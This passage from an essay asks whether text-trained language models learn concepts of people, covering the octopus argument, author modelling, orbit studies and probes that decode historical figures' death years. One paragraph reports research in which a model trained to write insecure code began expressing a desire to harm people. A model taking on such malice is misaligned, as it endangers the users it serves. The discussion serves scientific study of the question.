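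Some of the abilities behind this appear before children can say much. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a study in which babies of ten or eleven months took account of whether a person's eyes were open when deciding whether to follow her gaze. In another, toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a word from someone attending to the same object as they were, but not from a speaker behind a screen. These studies show that young children track attention, which is less demanding than tracking beliefs. By about age four or five, most children can say what a character with a false belief will do.

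In adults, understanding people also seems to be partly separate from language. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) reviews brain scans showing that the areas that respond when people read, listen or speak do not respond when they reason about someone's state of mind, which uses a different network. People with global aphasia, who have lost almost all their language, can still reason about cause and effect and handle complicated social situations. But children who get access to language late also develop social reasoning late, so language probably helps to build the ability. We also can't determine from the layout of the human brain how else a program might acquire it.

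One reason to expect this kind of knowledge to be harder for a model to learn from text is that it does little to reduce the training penalty. Suppose a page of a biography has 500 tokens and an average penalty of 2 per token, or 1,000 in all. If understanding the subject's motives matters for only five of those tokens, and raises the probability of each from 0.5 to 0.9, it lowers the total by about 3, or 0.3 per cent. A model could be poor at understanding motives and still predict the page almost as well as one that understood them. Another reason, which Mahowald and colleagues give for common sense in general, is that people write mostly about what is new or unusual and leave out what everybody knows. Both reasons suggest that a model learns this knowledge slowly, but they don't show that it never does, since small reductions add up over trillions of tokens.

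### Fluent language and what it leaves out

Mahowald and colleagues distinguish two kinds of language skill. *Formal competence* is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as the rule that the verb in "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" agrees with "dogs", not "bedroom". *Functional competence* is the ability to use language in the world, which also takes reasoning, knowledge of facts, keeping track of a changing situation, and understanding people. When someone says "Water!", a listener needs only formal competence to know what the word means. But the listener has to work out what the speaker wants in order to tell whether they are dying of thirst, pointing out a stream or summoning a waiter.

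People are used to speakers who can both use language and reason, and Mahowald and colleagues think this leads to two opposite errors. One is to conclude that a program that writes well must also think well. The other is to conclude that a program that reasons badly can't have learned much about language.

By 2024, language models had formal competence close to the human level in English. On a test that asks which of two similar sentences is grammatical, a model trained on roughly as much language as a child might hear scored 86 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for people. Models could also make verbs agree with their subjects in nonsense sentences like "the colorless green ideas I ate with the chair sleep". They can't have done this by remembering which words go together, because these words rarely appear together. Predicting words had evidently taught them something as abstract as the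 subject of a sentence. This counts against the view that models only recombine familiar word sequences, and makes it harder to rule out in advance that prediction could also teach them something abstract about people.

A model can learn a grammatical form without learning what follows from it. Mahowald and colleagues give the example of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics". Models recognised when a sentence of this kind was well formed, but when they were also told that the syntax was better, they had trouble inferring that the semantics was better too. The same gap could appear in writing about people. A model could write that the more Beethoven feared discovery, the more he kept to himself, and still fail to work out what he would do once the fear had gone.

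The two kinds of competence also improved at different rates. Models about the size of GPT-2 already had good grammar, and performance then levelled off near the maximum. Functional competence remained patchy in much larger models, and developers often improved it with extra training or by connecting the models to other software. This difference is some of the best evidence that concepts of people are harder to learn, because it shows that a model can master one part of language while remaining much worse at another.

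This evidence is limited because functional competence includes arithmetic and general knowledge as well as understanding people, and because choosing between two sentences may be easier than completing a chain of reasoning. Mahowald and colleagues think a model trained on language might acquire functional competence, since so much of what people know is written down. They guess that a successful model would need or benefit from separate mechanisms for formal and functional competence, as the brain has. Designers could build these in, or they might develop during training, in which case a model trained only to predict words could end up with a part that specialises in people.

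### The octopus

A year before the "stochastic parrots" paper, Bender and Koller argued that a system can't learn meaning from form alone, even in principle. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker could intend to communicate with it. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i, and text contains only the e's.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages over an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and has never seen the islands, but he is very good at finding patterns, and in time he can predict B's replies. Then he cuts the cable and answers A himself. He can manage small talk. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, he can only say something like "Cool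 idea, great job!", because B used to say that in reply to similar messages. Later, a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus can't help because he has no idea what a bear or a stick is. GPT-2 generated "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller prompted it with much the same plea.

The story combines two separate abilities. The octopus can't pick out a coconut from a row of objects, and it isn't obvious that any amount of telegraph traffic would change that. But giving useful advice about a bear requires knowing how bears, sticks and frightened people behave, which a great deal of writing describes. Chatbots now give sensible answers to questions about bears. The web is full of advice about bears, whereas the octopus had only the small talk of two people, but Bender and Koller can't appeal to this difference in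 reply, because they say their argument holds regardless of the amount of text.

Bender and Koller also argue that people constantly think of new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies. This assumes that memorising is his only option. An octopus who had worked out some of what A believed and wanted could answer new messages, much as a child who knows long multiplication can do new sums. Bender and Koller think recovering intentions from form is hopeless without a way to make and test guesses about them. The computer scientist Jacob Andreas, among others, thinks predicting what a writer will say next can lead a model to represent the writer's intentions.

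Another of their thought experiments shows more clearly what text might provide. Suppose someone trains a model on all the Java programs posted on GitHub, without showing it what any program does when it runs. Bender and Koller argue that the model could not run a program and give the correct output. They concede that programmers often include short tests that specify what a program should return for a given input, and that a learner equipped to recognise these would have some access to meaning.

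Stories about people contain something like these tests. In a novel, readers may learn what a character believes and wants, and a few lines later what she does. A model trained on the novel is corrected if it predicted something else, as it is for any other wrong prediction. It doesn't need to see her act, because the text contains both the causes and the result. The octopus argument is therefore stronger for tasks that end outside language, such as finding a coconut, than for predicting whether a man described in a letter would accept an invitation. Text could still be a poor source for learning to make such predictions, because characters in books may behave differently from real people and writers often don't know why someone acted.

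### Whether "Beethoven" refers to Beethoven

In *Three ideas from linguistics that everyone in AI should know*, a 2022 essay written with Elliot Murphy, the psychologist Gary Marcus argues that language models lack a connection between words and the world. When someone says that the cat is on the mat, she usually has a particular cat in mind. If she means Felix and her listener pictures Furrball, they have misunderstood each other, even though both know all the words. Marcus argues that a program that only predicts the next word has no particular cat in mind.

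A second thing he finds missing is what he calls a cognitive model, a lasting representation of things and people and how they are related, which a listener updates as she learns more. His example is a question that OpenAI put to one of its models about why it is important to eat socks after meditating. The model replied that some experts believe it helps the brain to come out of its altered state. According to Marcus, it had no representation of what experts believe that it could have checked. (The third missing element on his list is the ability to work out what a whole phrase means from its parts and their arrangement.)

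Philosophers have a reply to the complaint about reference. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine a student, Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which says that he proved arithmetic incomplete. Kurt Gödel actually proved this. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though Gödel fits the description. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not be saying anything about anyone.

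Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. His beliefs and experiences have little to do with it. Similarly, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false when she points to an elm and calls it a beech. In philosophy, *externalism* is the view that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head. It answers the argument that a model receives only strings of symbols. People wrote those strings, and their uses of "Beethoven" go back to Beethoven, whether or not the model can trace the history.

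The question then is whether a language model belongs to the community that uses the name, as Luke does and the ants don't. Mandelkern and Linzen leave this open. They consider the objection that a speaker must intend to use a name as other people use it, and reply that this intention can't be very demanding, since small children refer to things without thinking about reference. They also imagine Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen and has learned to write messages on it. Most people would accept that Izzy can write about Peano. But Izzy has a human mind, and someone who doubts that a model has intentions will doubt that the comparison applies to models.

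Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, their argument does little to show that models have concepts of people. On their account, reference requires so little knowledge that Luke can refer to Peano without any substantial true belief about him. A program that called Beethoven a blind painter could likewise be referring to the right man and still be useless for predicting what he would do. Marcus's complaint about missing cognitive models is therefore more important, and answering it requires a different argument.

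In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) offer a related reply about the numbers inside a model. They distinguish five senses of "grounded" and argue that the important one is whether a system's internal states refer to things in the world. They think some text-trained models meet this condition, particularly those trained further on human feedback. They also argue that cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting it.

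Human feedback is a plausible source of such a connection, because raters care to some extent whether an answer is true. It would presumably work better for facts that raters can easily check, such as the capital of France, than for facts they seldom know, such as how well Beethoven heard in 1801. In the second case, they may just prefer the answer that sounds right. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that grounded states amount to understanding.

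### Claims about old models and claims of principle

Lake and Murphy tested models that are now obsolete, and they drew cautious conclusions. They note that researchers have often said some kind of program could never do a given task, and that later versions often did it. They argued that the much larger GPT-3, which appeared in 2020, was no closer to having goals or firm beliefs, but they had not been able to test it. Their lasting claim is that models trained on text alone won't explain how *people* understand words. That could be true even if a model had excellent concepts of people, because it might have acquired them in a way that no child does.

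Marcus was also writing about the systems of his day. He complained that large language models, unlike Siri, didn't act on requests by operating other software, but by 2024 Mahowald and colleagues could describe several that did. He is less strict than Bender about what is possible in principle. He calls her case "perhaps slightly overstated" and allows that a system trained purely on sentences might build a representation of the world, especially if it started with some built-in knowledge.

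Only Bender and Koller say that learning meaning this way is impossible, and their claim is narrower than people often notice. They define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text. They say their argument doesn't apply when the training data include something beyond form, and they allow that even labels stating how two pieces of text are related might teach a model some aspects of meaning. Most chatbots now receive further training after learning to predict text. How much this training adds beyond the text itself is debatable, but a proof that prediction alone can't produce meaning would no longer settle what these chatbots have learned.

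## The view that predicting text well requires modelling its authors

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks a system has to model the people who wrote a text to predict it really well. Bender and Koller think a system trained only to predict text has no way to do this. In a 2023 interview, when Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether a program that learns to predict what people write could ever do more than copy them. Sutskever answered that to predict the next token well is to "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He agreed that this is statistics, but asked what produces the statistics. He argued that people's thoughts, feelings and ways of doing things shape what they write, and that a model could infer all of these by learning to predict the next token.

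Sutskever also argued that a model that had learned how people's characteristics shape their behaviour could combine characteristics that no real person has had together. If asked what someone of great insight, wisdom and ability would do, it might give a good answer even if no such person had ever lived. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

The further claim that a model can outdo the people it learned from is much less secure. Training corrects a model when it mispredicts something a person wrote. A person wiser than everyone in the data wrote none of it, so training never corrects the model's idea of her. Experiments are the best way to settle whether a model can outdo those people. The claim that prediction leads a model to represent ordinary writers doesn't depend on the answer.

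### From a writer's mind to the page

The computer scientist Jacob Andreas had already worked out a more careful version of the idea in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), which begins with how a text comes about. A writer's beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be lead her to intend to tell somebody something, and that intention leads her to choose certain words. Only the words reach the training data, so her beliefs, desires and intention are latent variables, like the time of year in Karkada and colleagues' study of the months.

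A model can predict text better if it works out what sort of person is writing. Andreas gives the example of a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone believes this, so what most people write about rutabagas is little help in predicting what comes next. To continue the sentence plausibly, a model has to guess what else someone who wrote it would believe.

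One can write the forecast as a sum over possible authors:

P(next words | text so far) = Σₐ P(a | text so far) × P(next words | a, text so far)

Here *a* stands for a possible author, meaning a set of beliefs and desires rather than a name. The formula averages predictions of what each author would write next, weighting each author by how likely they are to have written the text so far. That weight depends on how common such people are and how likely they would be to write those words.

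### A man who declines dinners

Suppose a model is given the letters of a man who keeps declining dinner invitations. Among men who write such letters, 70 per cent dislike company and 30 per cent are hiding deafness. In one letter he asks an old friend to speak up when they next meet, a request that a man who hides his deafness from strangers might well make to a friend. The model has to estimate the chance that the next line mentions a doctor.

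| | Dislikes company | Hides deafness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of such writers | 70% | 30% |
| Chance of asking a friend to speak up | 5% | 50% |
| Share multiplied by chance | 3.5% | 15% |
| Probability after the request | 19% | 81% |
| Chance that the next line mentions a doctor | 5% | 60% |

Before the request, the forecast for the doctor is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.215, or about 22 per cent. The request is ten times as likely from a man who is hiding deafness, so the probability that he is hiding it rises from 30 per cent to 15/18.5, or about 81 per cent. The forecast for the doctor becomes 0.19 × 0.05 + 0.81 × 0.6, or about 50 per cent.

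Training rewards better predictions. In this example, the doctor appears after about half of such requests. When he does, a model that revises its estimate of the writer receives a penalty of 0.70 instead of 1.54. When he doesn't, its penalty is 0.69 instead of 0.24. Revising the estimate therefore lowers its average penalty on this point from 0.88 to 0.69, and the model can do this without being told that the man is deaf.

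### What Andreas found in models

Andreas claims that real language models sometimes form partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author and of the people in it, and that these representations affect what the models write next. He doesn't claim that a model as a whole believes or wants anything. The same model may write as a believer in one document and as a sceptic in the next.

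Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where the two contradict each other. Each article consists of ten propositions that its author believes and has no label giving the author's type. He generated 10,000 articles and trained a small network on them, with an older design than the transformer.

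When the network wrote new articles, 31 per cent were consistent with an A-type author, 33 per cent with a B-type author, and 36 per cent only with an O-type author. Most of the new articles therefore did not mix the two sets of beliefs, although the encyclopedia as a whole contradicted itself. A probe applied at the fifth token identified the author's type in 98 per cent of new articles, which may be about as accurate as possible. If each token is a proposition and the two sets are the same size with no overlap, an O-type author will draw all five propositions from one set one time in sixteen. O-type authors write a third of the articles, so even a perfect reader would misjudge about 2 per cent.

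Andreas also set the network's starting activations to their average over A-type articles, and it then produced A-type propositions 89 per cent of the time. So the network had learned a hidden fact about the author and could use it to generate text. But an author in this encyclopedia is only a set of propositions that appear together, and a table of which propositions share an article would probably be enough to recover the sets. These authors also have no aims, and Andreas acknowledges that real people do not write random lists of facts. The experiment leaves open whether a network could predict what a writer with a particular aim would say.

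Two experiments with real text have been cited as evidence for this view. In 2017, Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever trained a model on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. A single number in the model's activations predicted with 92 per cent accuracy whether a review was favourable, and fixing that number high or low made the model write praise or complaints respectively. In the other experiment, Belinda Li and colleagues gave models instructions for simple laboratory work. When they edited a model's representation of a beaker so that the beaker was empty, the model never wrote an instruction to pour it out.

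The experiment that comes closest to testing whether a model represents a writer's desires uses questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, the model answered truthfully about 38 per cent of the time. This rose to 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith" who had thought about them carefully, and fell below 20 per cent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Neither prompt contained any information about the test questions, so the model must already have had some of the true answers and given them more often when the supposed author cared about the truth. Because careful people write careful prose, the experiment can't show whether the model was representing the author's concern for truth or had simply learned that careful prose tends to contain true statements.

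Andreas reports that even with Professor Smith, the model got 42 per cent of the questions wrong. Given the sentence "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died", GPT-3 added that she always made it for the narrator as a child, which no author with a coherent memory would say. He says the experiments, all in English, show narrow slices of belief and desire that are useful for particular tasks. He adds that programs that have to discover hidden variables without labels often settle on the wrong ones, and that models could then read only a few thousand tokens at once, too few to hold everything a person believes and wants. He also doubts that a network with a fixed amount of calculation per token can do the open-ended search that planning requires.

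### Cheaper cues

The sum over authors gives the right forecast, but a model can get the same number without modelling any authors. In 20,000 sets of letters from men who decline dinners, 3,700 would contain the request to speak up, and 1,835 of these, also about 50 per cent, would go on to mention a doctor. A program that had only counted these cases would predict the mention of a doctor as well as one that had inferred why the man stayed at home.

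Counting every combination of clues becomes impractical as clues accumulate, as it does with long sequences of words. Twenty clues, each either present or absent, can occur in over a million combinations, but a program that uses the two motives needs only 41 numbers: one for the share of men who are hiding deafness and two for each clue. This is a good reason to expect a model to find something like the motive.

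But a program can do the same calculation by giving every clue a fixed weight and adding up the weights, as long as the clues are independent once the motive is known. "Hiding deafness" is then just a name for the total. The program doesn't have to represent why a deaf man would avoid a dinner or what he would do if he were cured. The hidden variable doesn't have to be a person either. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026), a theoretical paper, also treats each document as starting from a hidden context that affects which words come next, and the mathematics works equally well if that context is a topic or a style.

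The difference matters when one fact changes what another means. If the letter adds that the old friend mumbles, either kind of man might ask him to speak up. The request is then no longer evidence of the man's motive, so the forecast for the doctor should fall back to 22 per cent. A program with a fixed weight for the request would still give 50 per cent. Training therefore rewards a model for understanding people only where simpler cues fail, and only as often as such cases appear in the text. Even then, the model may learn an exception for mumbling friends long before it learns why people ask each other to speak up.

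Training also isn't guaranteed to find the best possible predictor, because it adjusts a network of limited size in small steps and then stops. In the biography example, understanding the subject's motives lowered the penalty only slightly, and many other small improvements compete for the same parameters. Sutskever's argument is about a model that predicts well enough, but it leaves open how well that is and whether any model has reached that level.

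### Two ways to predict an orbit

Even a very accurate model may not rely on the true cause of what it predicts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits of planets. It predicted the planets' paths accurately, even in solar systems outside its training data. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. A model that already used Newton's laws should have learned this easily, but this model's predictions implied a meaningless law of gravity, and a different one for different parts of the data.

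Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that a transformer's design strongly affected what it learned about orbits. They gave their models exact coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Models that could see a long stretch of an orbit learned to fit an ellipse to it and continue the curve, much as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did. When the researchers let a model see only the most recent positions, it learned to represent forces, as Newton did. The models developed these two different inner structures from the same kind of data, and could predict where a planet would go next with either one.

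A model could predict a man's habits by extending past patterns, without understanding his reasons. It could predict that Beethoven would keep avoiding company because he had done so in 1801 and 1802. A model that understood his reasons would make the same prediction until those reasons changed, as they apparently had by the dinner in the Vienna hotel in 1825. This is a serious problem for the view that good prediction proves a model understands people.

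The comparison is somewhat unfair to language models. A simulated planet never departs from its past pattern of motion, so the training data did not penalise curve-fitting. Novels and letters describe many people who break long-standing habits, often with the reason given a few lines earlier. Training on text about people may therefore favour learning causes more strongly than training on orbits does, but a model's accuracy on ordinary text does not show how strongly.

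### Replies from the defenders

Defenders of the view can accept that models use simple cues first. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* describes a medical record in which a bat farmer has a cough and then develops a fever. A weak model can guess the fever because "cough" and "fever" often appear near each other. The newsletter argues that a network must at some point build a theory of the disease to keep getting more accurate. This is a sensible account of where training pushes models, but "at some point" leaves open whether a given model has built one.

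In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that training a program to predict the next token doesn't limit it to word statistics. He says people who think it does are confusing the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a maths problem isn't thinking about reproduction. He also cites predictive coding, a theory that the brain itself learns largely by predicting its next sensory input. The best way to predict what a tiger will do is to know something about tigers, and he thinks the need to predict text likewise leads AI systems to form a model of the world.

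His example is a study in which researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, examined how the model predicts where a line of text will break. They found that Claude represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a spiral in a six-dimensional space, then rotates the spiral to compare that number with others. Predicting a line break is a next-token task, and Claude's method is much more like measuring than consulting a list of words that tend to precede line breaks.

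Alexander is right that "it only predicts the next token" doesn't tell us what a model has learned, but his examples don't show that it has learned about people. Line breaks follow a simple rule, and the text shows immediately whether the model predicted one correctly, whereas it may never reveal a writer's motive. His analogy also gives some support to the opposing view. He mentions a monk who swears never to have children, using a brain that evolution shaped for having them. Similarly, training a model to predict text can leave it without some of what would help it predict.

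Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), all at Anthropic, give a current version of the argument in *The Persona Selection Model*, building partly on Andreas. They describe a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. When a Claude model trained only to predict text continued the story, David gave her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues say that writing this requires modelling what both characters believe and want. "Requires" seems too strong, because the treacherous colleague is a stock character and a model could have picked up the plot from other stories.

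Their evidence from further training is harder to dismiss. Researchers trained a model to answer simple programming requests with code that contained security holes. The model then began expressing a desire to harm people in conversations unrelated to programming. Marks and colleagues argue that someone who secretly puts holes in a stranger's program probably means harm, so the training made the model's character more malicious in general. When researchers used the same code but had the user explicitly ask for insecure code, the wider malice did not appear.

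This closely resembles the case of the friend who mumbles. The code is the same in both versions, but in the second the user asks for insecure code, so writing it is no longer evidence of anything bad about the author. The result is what one would expect if the model were inferring an author's motives, but there are simpler explanations. Insecure code and malicious talk may appear on the same websites, which would account for the malice. A model whose users ask for insecure code may just learn to write it on request, which would account for the malice disappearing. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their own account is.

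### Sutskever's later remarks

Sutskever had left OpenAI and was running his own company, Safe Superintelligence, when he spoke to Patel again in November 2025. In that interview, *Ilya Sutskever — We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described a model that fixes one bug in a program by introducing another, then brings back the first when the user complains. He compared such models to a student who practises for programming contests for 10,000 hours and can readily use every technique, but does less well in his later career than a student who practised for 100. He said that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the text that a model has and knows much less, but knows it more deeply. He expected current methods to improve for some time and then "peter out".

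He didn't withdraw his 2023 argument. He still described the training text as "the whole world as projected by people onto text", including people's thoughts. He also suggested that some of the trouble comes from later stages of training, in which companies choose tasks that resemble the tests they want their models to do well on. The original claim was about a model that predicts well enough, so the faults of existing models can't refute it.

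Sutskever's remarks about poor generalisation do weaken a conclusion that people often draw from this view, that models must have worked out what people are like because they already predict text so well. A model that knew why people act as they do should cope fairly well when circumstances change, and a model that relied more on superficial cues would be expected to generalise poorly. Sutskever was also less sure about emotions than he had been in 2023, when he listed feelings among the things that a model could deduce from predicting text. In 2025 Patel asked whether a model could also acquire from text the kind of guidance that emotions give people when they make decisions. Sutskever said that it could, but that this was "not 100% obvious". The two answers are compatible, because predicting that a man will be ashamed is different from being guided by shame. The later remarks are harder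 to reconcile with his hope that a model could work out what someone wiser than anyone in its data would do, since that would take the kind of generalisation he now finds lacking.

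## Whether decoding a historical person's dates shows more than word association

Researchers can study what an existing model has learned about real people by looking inside it for a fact that is easy to check, such as a person's year of death. This is a much simpler fact than a person's motive, but reference works record it for tens of thousands of people, so researchers can compare what they find in the model with the recorded year.

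Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for representations of dates and places in Meta's Llama-2 models. They asked whether language models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or representations that reflect the real world, and they thought their results supported the second.

### Reading a year of death from a name

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six lists. Three were of places, one each for the world, the United States and New York City. A fourth had songs, films and books with their release dates, and a fifth had New York Times headlines. The sixth had 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, including Cleopatra, Dante and Carl Sagan, with at most 350 of the best-known people from each decade.

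The researchers gave the model one name at a time and recorded the activations at the name's last token in every layer. They then trained a probe on the activations for some of the names and tested it on the others. The training penalised large weights, which made it harder for the probe to memorise its examples.

The probe's score is R², which compares its errors with the errors from always guessing the average year. R² is calculated by dividing the sum of the probe's squared errors by the same sum for the average guess, then subtracting the result from 1. Perfect predictions score 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

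A probe that predicts death years can have a high R² and still make large errors when the dates cover many centuries. Dante died in 1321, Beethoven in 1827 and Sagan in 1996. Guessing the average, about 1715, for all three gives squared errors that total about 247,000. A probe that missed each date by 100 years would have a total of 30,000, so its R² would be 1 − 30,000/247,000, or about 0.88.

The probe predicted year of death with an R² of 0.79 on the smallest Llama-2 model (7 billion parameters) and 0.84 on the largest (70 billion). For the locations of places around the world, the scores were 0.88 and 0.91. Accuracy rose through roughly the first half of a model's layers and then levelled off. A more flexible probe, which could do more than add up weighted activations, did hardly any better.

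### Checks beyond the probe

Gurnee and Tegmark found that asking the model for the date or location barely changed the probe's accuracy, so the model seems to compute an approximate date or location as it processes the name, even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. They were surprised that putting ten random tokens before the name made the probe less accurate.

They also recognised a more serious problem, which is that a model might merely label each place with its country. A probe could learn from its training answers which latitude goes with "Peru" and which with "Norway", and produce a good map that existed only in the probe. Labels for centuries could produce a timeline in the same way. To test this, they trained the probe without the people from one century, then tested it on those people.

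For each person from a century left out of training, Gurnee and Tegmark calculated the share of other people whose predicted dates were closer to that person's true date than the person's own predicted date was. Random predictions would give 0.5. On the largest model, the share was 0.115 when the century was included in training and 0.119 when it was left out. Results were worse for countries, where the share rose from 0.071 to 0.164, and the predictions tended to put countries in the right direction from one another but in the wrong place. They called this weak evidence, because a model might also have broader labels that cut across countries or centuries.

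Being able to decode dates from the model doesn't show that the model uses them. To test whether it does, the researchers looked for individual neurons, single units in the network, whose activity varied with the date of whatever the text named. They fixed one such neuron in the smallest Llama-2 model at various values while the model completed prompts saying that a famous work "was written in 19". Changing the value changed the decade that the model predicted for all three works they tried, a song, a film and a book.

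Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, ran a much larger version of this test on the same model. Modell found a curve in its activations along which the songs, films and books used by Gurnee and Tegmark lie in order of release, then steered the activations for 1,400 of them towards different years on the curve. Steering in the first half of the network made the model more likely to give a year within two years of the target, but steering from about the 20th of its 32 layers onwards had no effect.

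So the model uses this kind of information when it states a date. But both experiments concerned works rather than people, and measured only the date the model gave. Neither tested whether steering a song's date from 1965 to 1995 also changed the style or audience the model described, as one would expect if the date were part of a wider understanding of the song.

Marcus replied in *muddles about models* that he had little doubt about the results but sharply disagreed with the conclusion, because "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". He quoted the paper as saying that language models learn "literal world models". The paper's current version claims only that they have basic ingredients of a world model, and it concedes that representing space and time is not the same as having a causal model of the world. The remaining disagreement is over whether the timeline is evidence of anything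 beyond word associations.

### The same probe on word embeddings

One way to settle this is to run the probe on static word embeddings, which contain only word associations, instead of on a language model's activations. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) does this using Gurnee and Tegmark's names and the same division into training and test sets. For a name of several words, it averages the words' embeddings. On year of death, the probe reached an R² of 0.42 with Word2Vec, 0.50 with GloVe and 0.57 with fastText, compared with the 0.79 to 0.84 that Gurnee and Tegmark had published for Llama-2.

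These scores fit Karkada and colleagues' finding that word-pair counts alone can put years in order. In a smaller analysis of 194 figures from Homer to Stephen Hawking, Barenholtz found that the names of people born earlier were closer to "ancient", "greek" and "mythology", and those of people born later were closer to "industrial" and "revolution". He also scored each name by subtracting its similarity to "ancient" from its similarity to "modern", much as Grand and colleagues had ordered animals by size. The scores correlated with birth year at 0.63.

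Odder clues to location included British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", which were closer to places further east, and the American university names "ucla" and "purdue", which were closer to places further west. A weighted sum of many such clues gives a rough longitude, even though none of the words is itself a longitude.

Llama-2 still did much better than averaged word embeddings, and most of the gain came from processing the name in context. Averaging the model's own input embeddings for all the tokens in a name gave an R² of 0.52 for year of death, about the same as the word embeddings. The size of the activations explains little of the gain. They contain far more numbers than the 300 per word in the embeddings, but when Barenholtz compressed the activations of Llama-2-7B to 300 numbers, R² fell only from 0.78 to 0.76.

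Barenholtz then fitted a formula that predicted the model's activations from the word embeddings, and subtracted its predictions from the activations. This removed a third or less of the variation in the activations, but the R² for year of death fell from 0.78 to about 0.3. Removing the same amount of variation in random directions had almost no effect. The information about dates in Llama-2 therefore overlaps heavily with that in the word embeddings. But the activations and the embeddings both reflect the same history, so some overlap would be likely even if the model had learned its dates in another way. This test can't show that the model's timeline consists of word associations.

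### Working out whom a name refers to

Averaged word embeddings can't distinguish people who share a name, a limitation that has little to do with time. Francis Bacon the philosopher died in 1626 and Francis Bacon the painter in 1992, but averaging the embeddings for "francis" and "bacon" gives the same numbers for both, and those numbers also reflect the use of "bacon" for the food. Barenholtz therefore also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which gives every person with a Wikipedia article a separate list of numbers. These entity embeddings are still static and still come from associations, but they differ for the two Bacons.

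Such lists exist for 63 per cent of the historical figures. The results for the 4,707 of them in the test set were as follows. (Pythia-2.8B is an older and smaller language model than Llama-2.)

| | R² for year of death | Median error in years |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.54 | 175 |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.62 | 160 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity embeddings | 0.80 | 109 |
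| Pythia-2.8B | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.82 | 84 |

The entity embeddings did better than Pythia and about as well as Llama-2 on R², where the difference from Llama-2 was small enough to be due to chance. But Llama-2 was closer for the typical person, with a median error of 84 years, compared with 109 for the entity embeddings. R² squares the errors, so a few very large ones can cancel out an advantage on most people. Confusing people with namesakes from other centuries would produce such errors, but this is only a guess about why Llama-2's R² wasn't higher.

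This result strongly supports the associationist side, but the comparison gives the entity embeddings a large advantage. Each entity embedding already belongs to an identified person, whereas a language model is given only a name. The model has to combine "Francis" and "Bacon" into a person, and the name alone doesn't settle which Francis Bacon is meant. Barenholtz points this out, and also that the entity embeddings come from Wikipedia, the source of the lists of people and places. The result shows that once people have been identified, fixed associations are enough to date them about as accurately as Llama-2-7B does.

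Working out who a sentence refers to is a substantial part of understanding it. A reader has to realise that "Wegeler's deaf friend" is Beethoven before he can use what he knows about Beethoven to interpret a sentence containing that phrase. A language model, unlike a static embedding, can use the surrounding words to identify him. But identifying someone doesn't require understanding him, because a program could recognise Beethoven in every sentence and still have only associations to attach to him.

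### Blurred timelines

The list covers nearly 2,800 years, so knowing roughly when someone lived is enough for a high R². Barenholtz calculated that knowing only each person's century would give an R² of 1.00 after rounding. Knowing only whether someone died before 500, between 500 and 1400, or later would give 0.80, slightly above Llama-2-7B's score on the full test set.

Within a single century, the probe's predictions barely reflected who died earlier. The correlation between predicted and actual years was 0.05 for GloVe, 0.10 for Pythia and 0.12 for Llama-2-7B, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation. Barenholtz concludes that the language models' advantage comes mostly from placing more people in the right century.

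A continuous but imprecise timeline would also produce low correlations within centuries, so these don't show that the models only sort people into centuries. Years of death in the test set have a standard deviation of about 450 years, so an R² of 0.78 leaves errors with a standard deviation of about 210 years. For deaths spread evenly through a single century, the standard deviation is only 29 years. If the errors are equally large at every date, a continuous timeline this imprecise should give a within-century correlation of about 0.12, and one as imprecise as GloVe's should give about 0.06. These figures almost exactly match what Barenholtz measured. The low correlations therefore show that the timelines are imprecise, but not whether they reflect more than word association.

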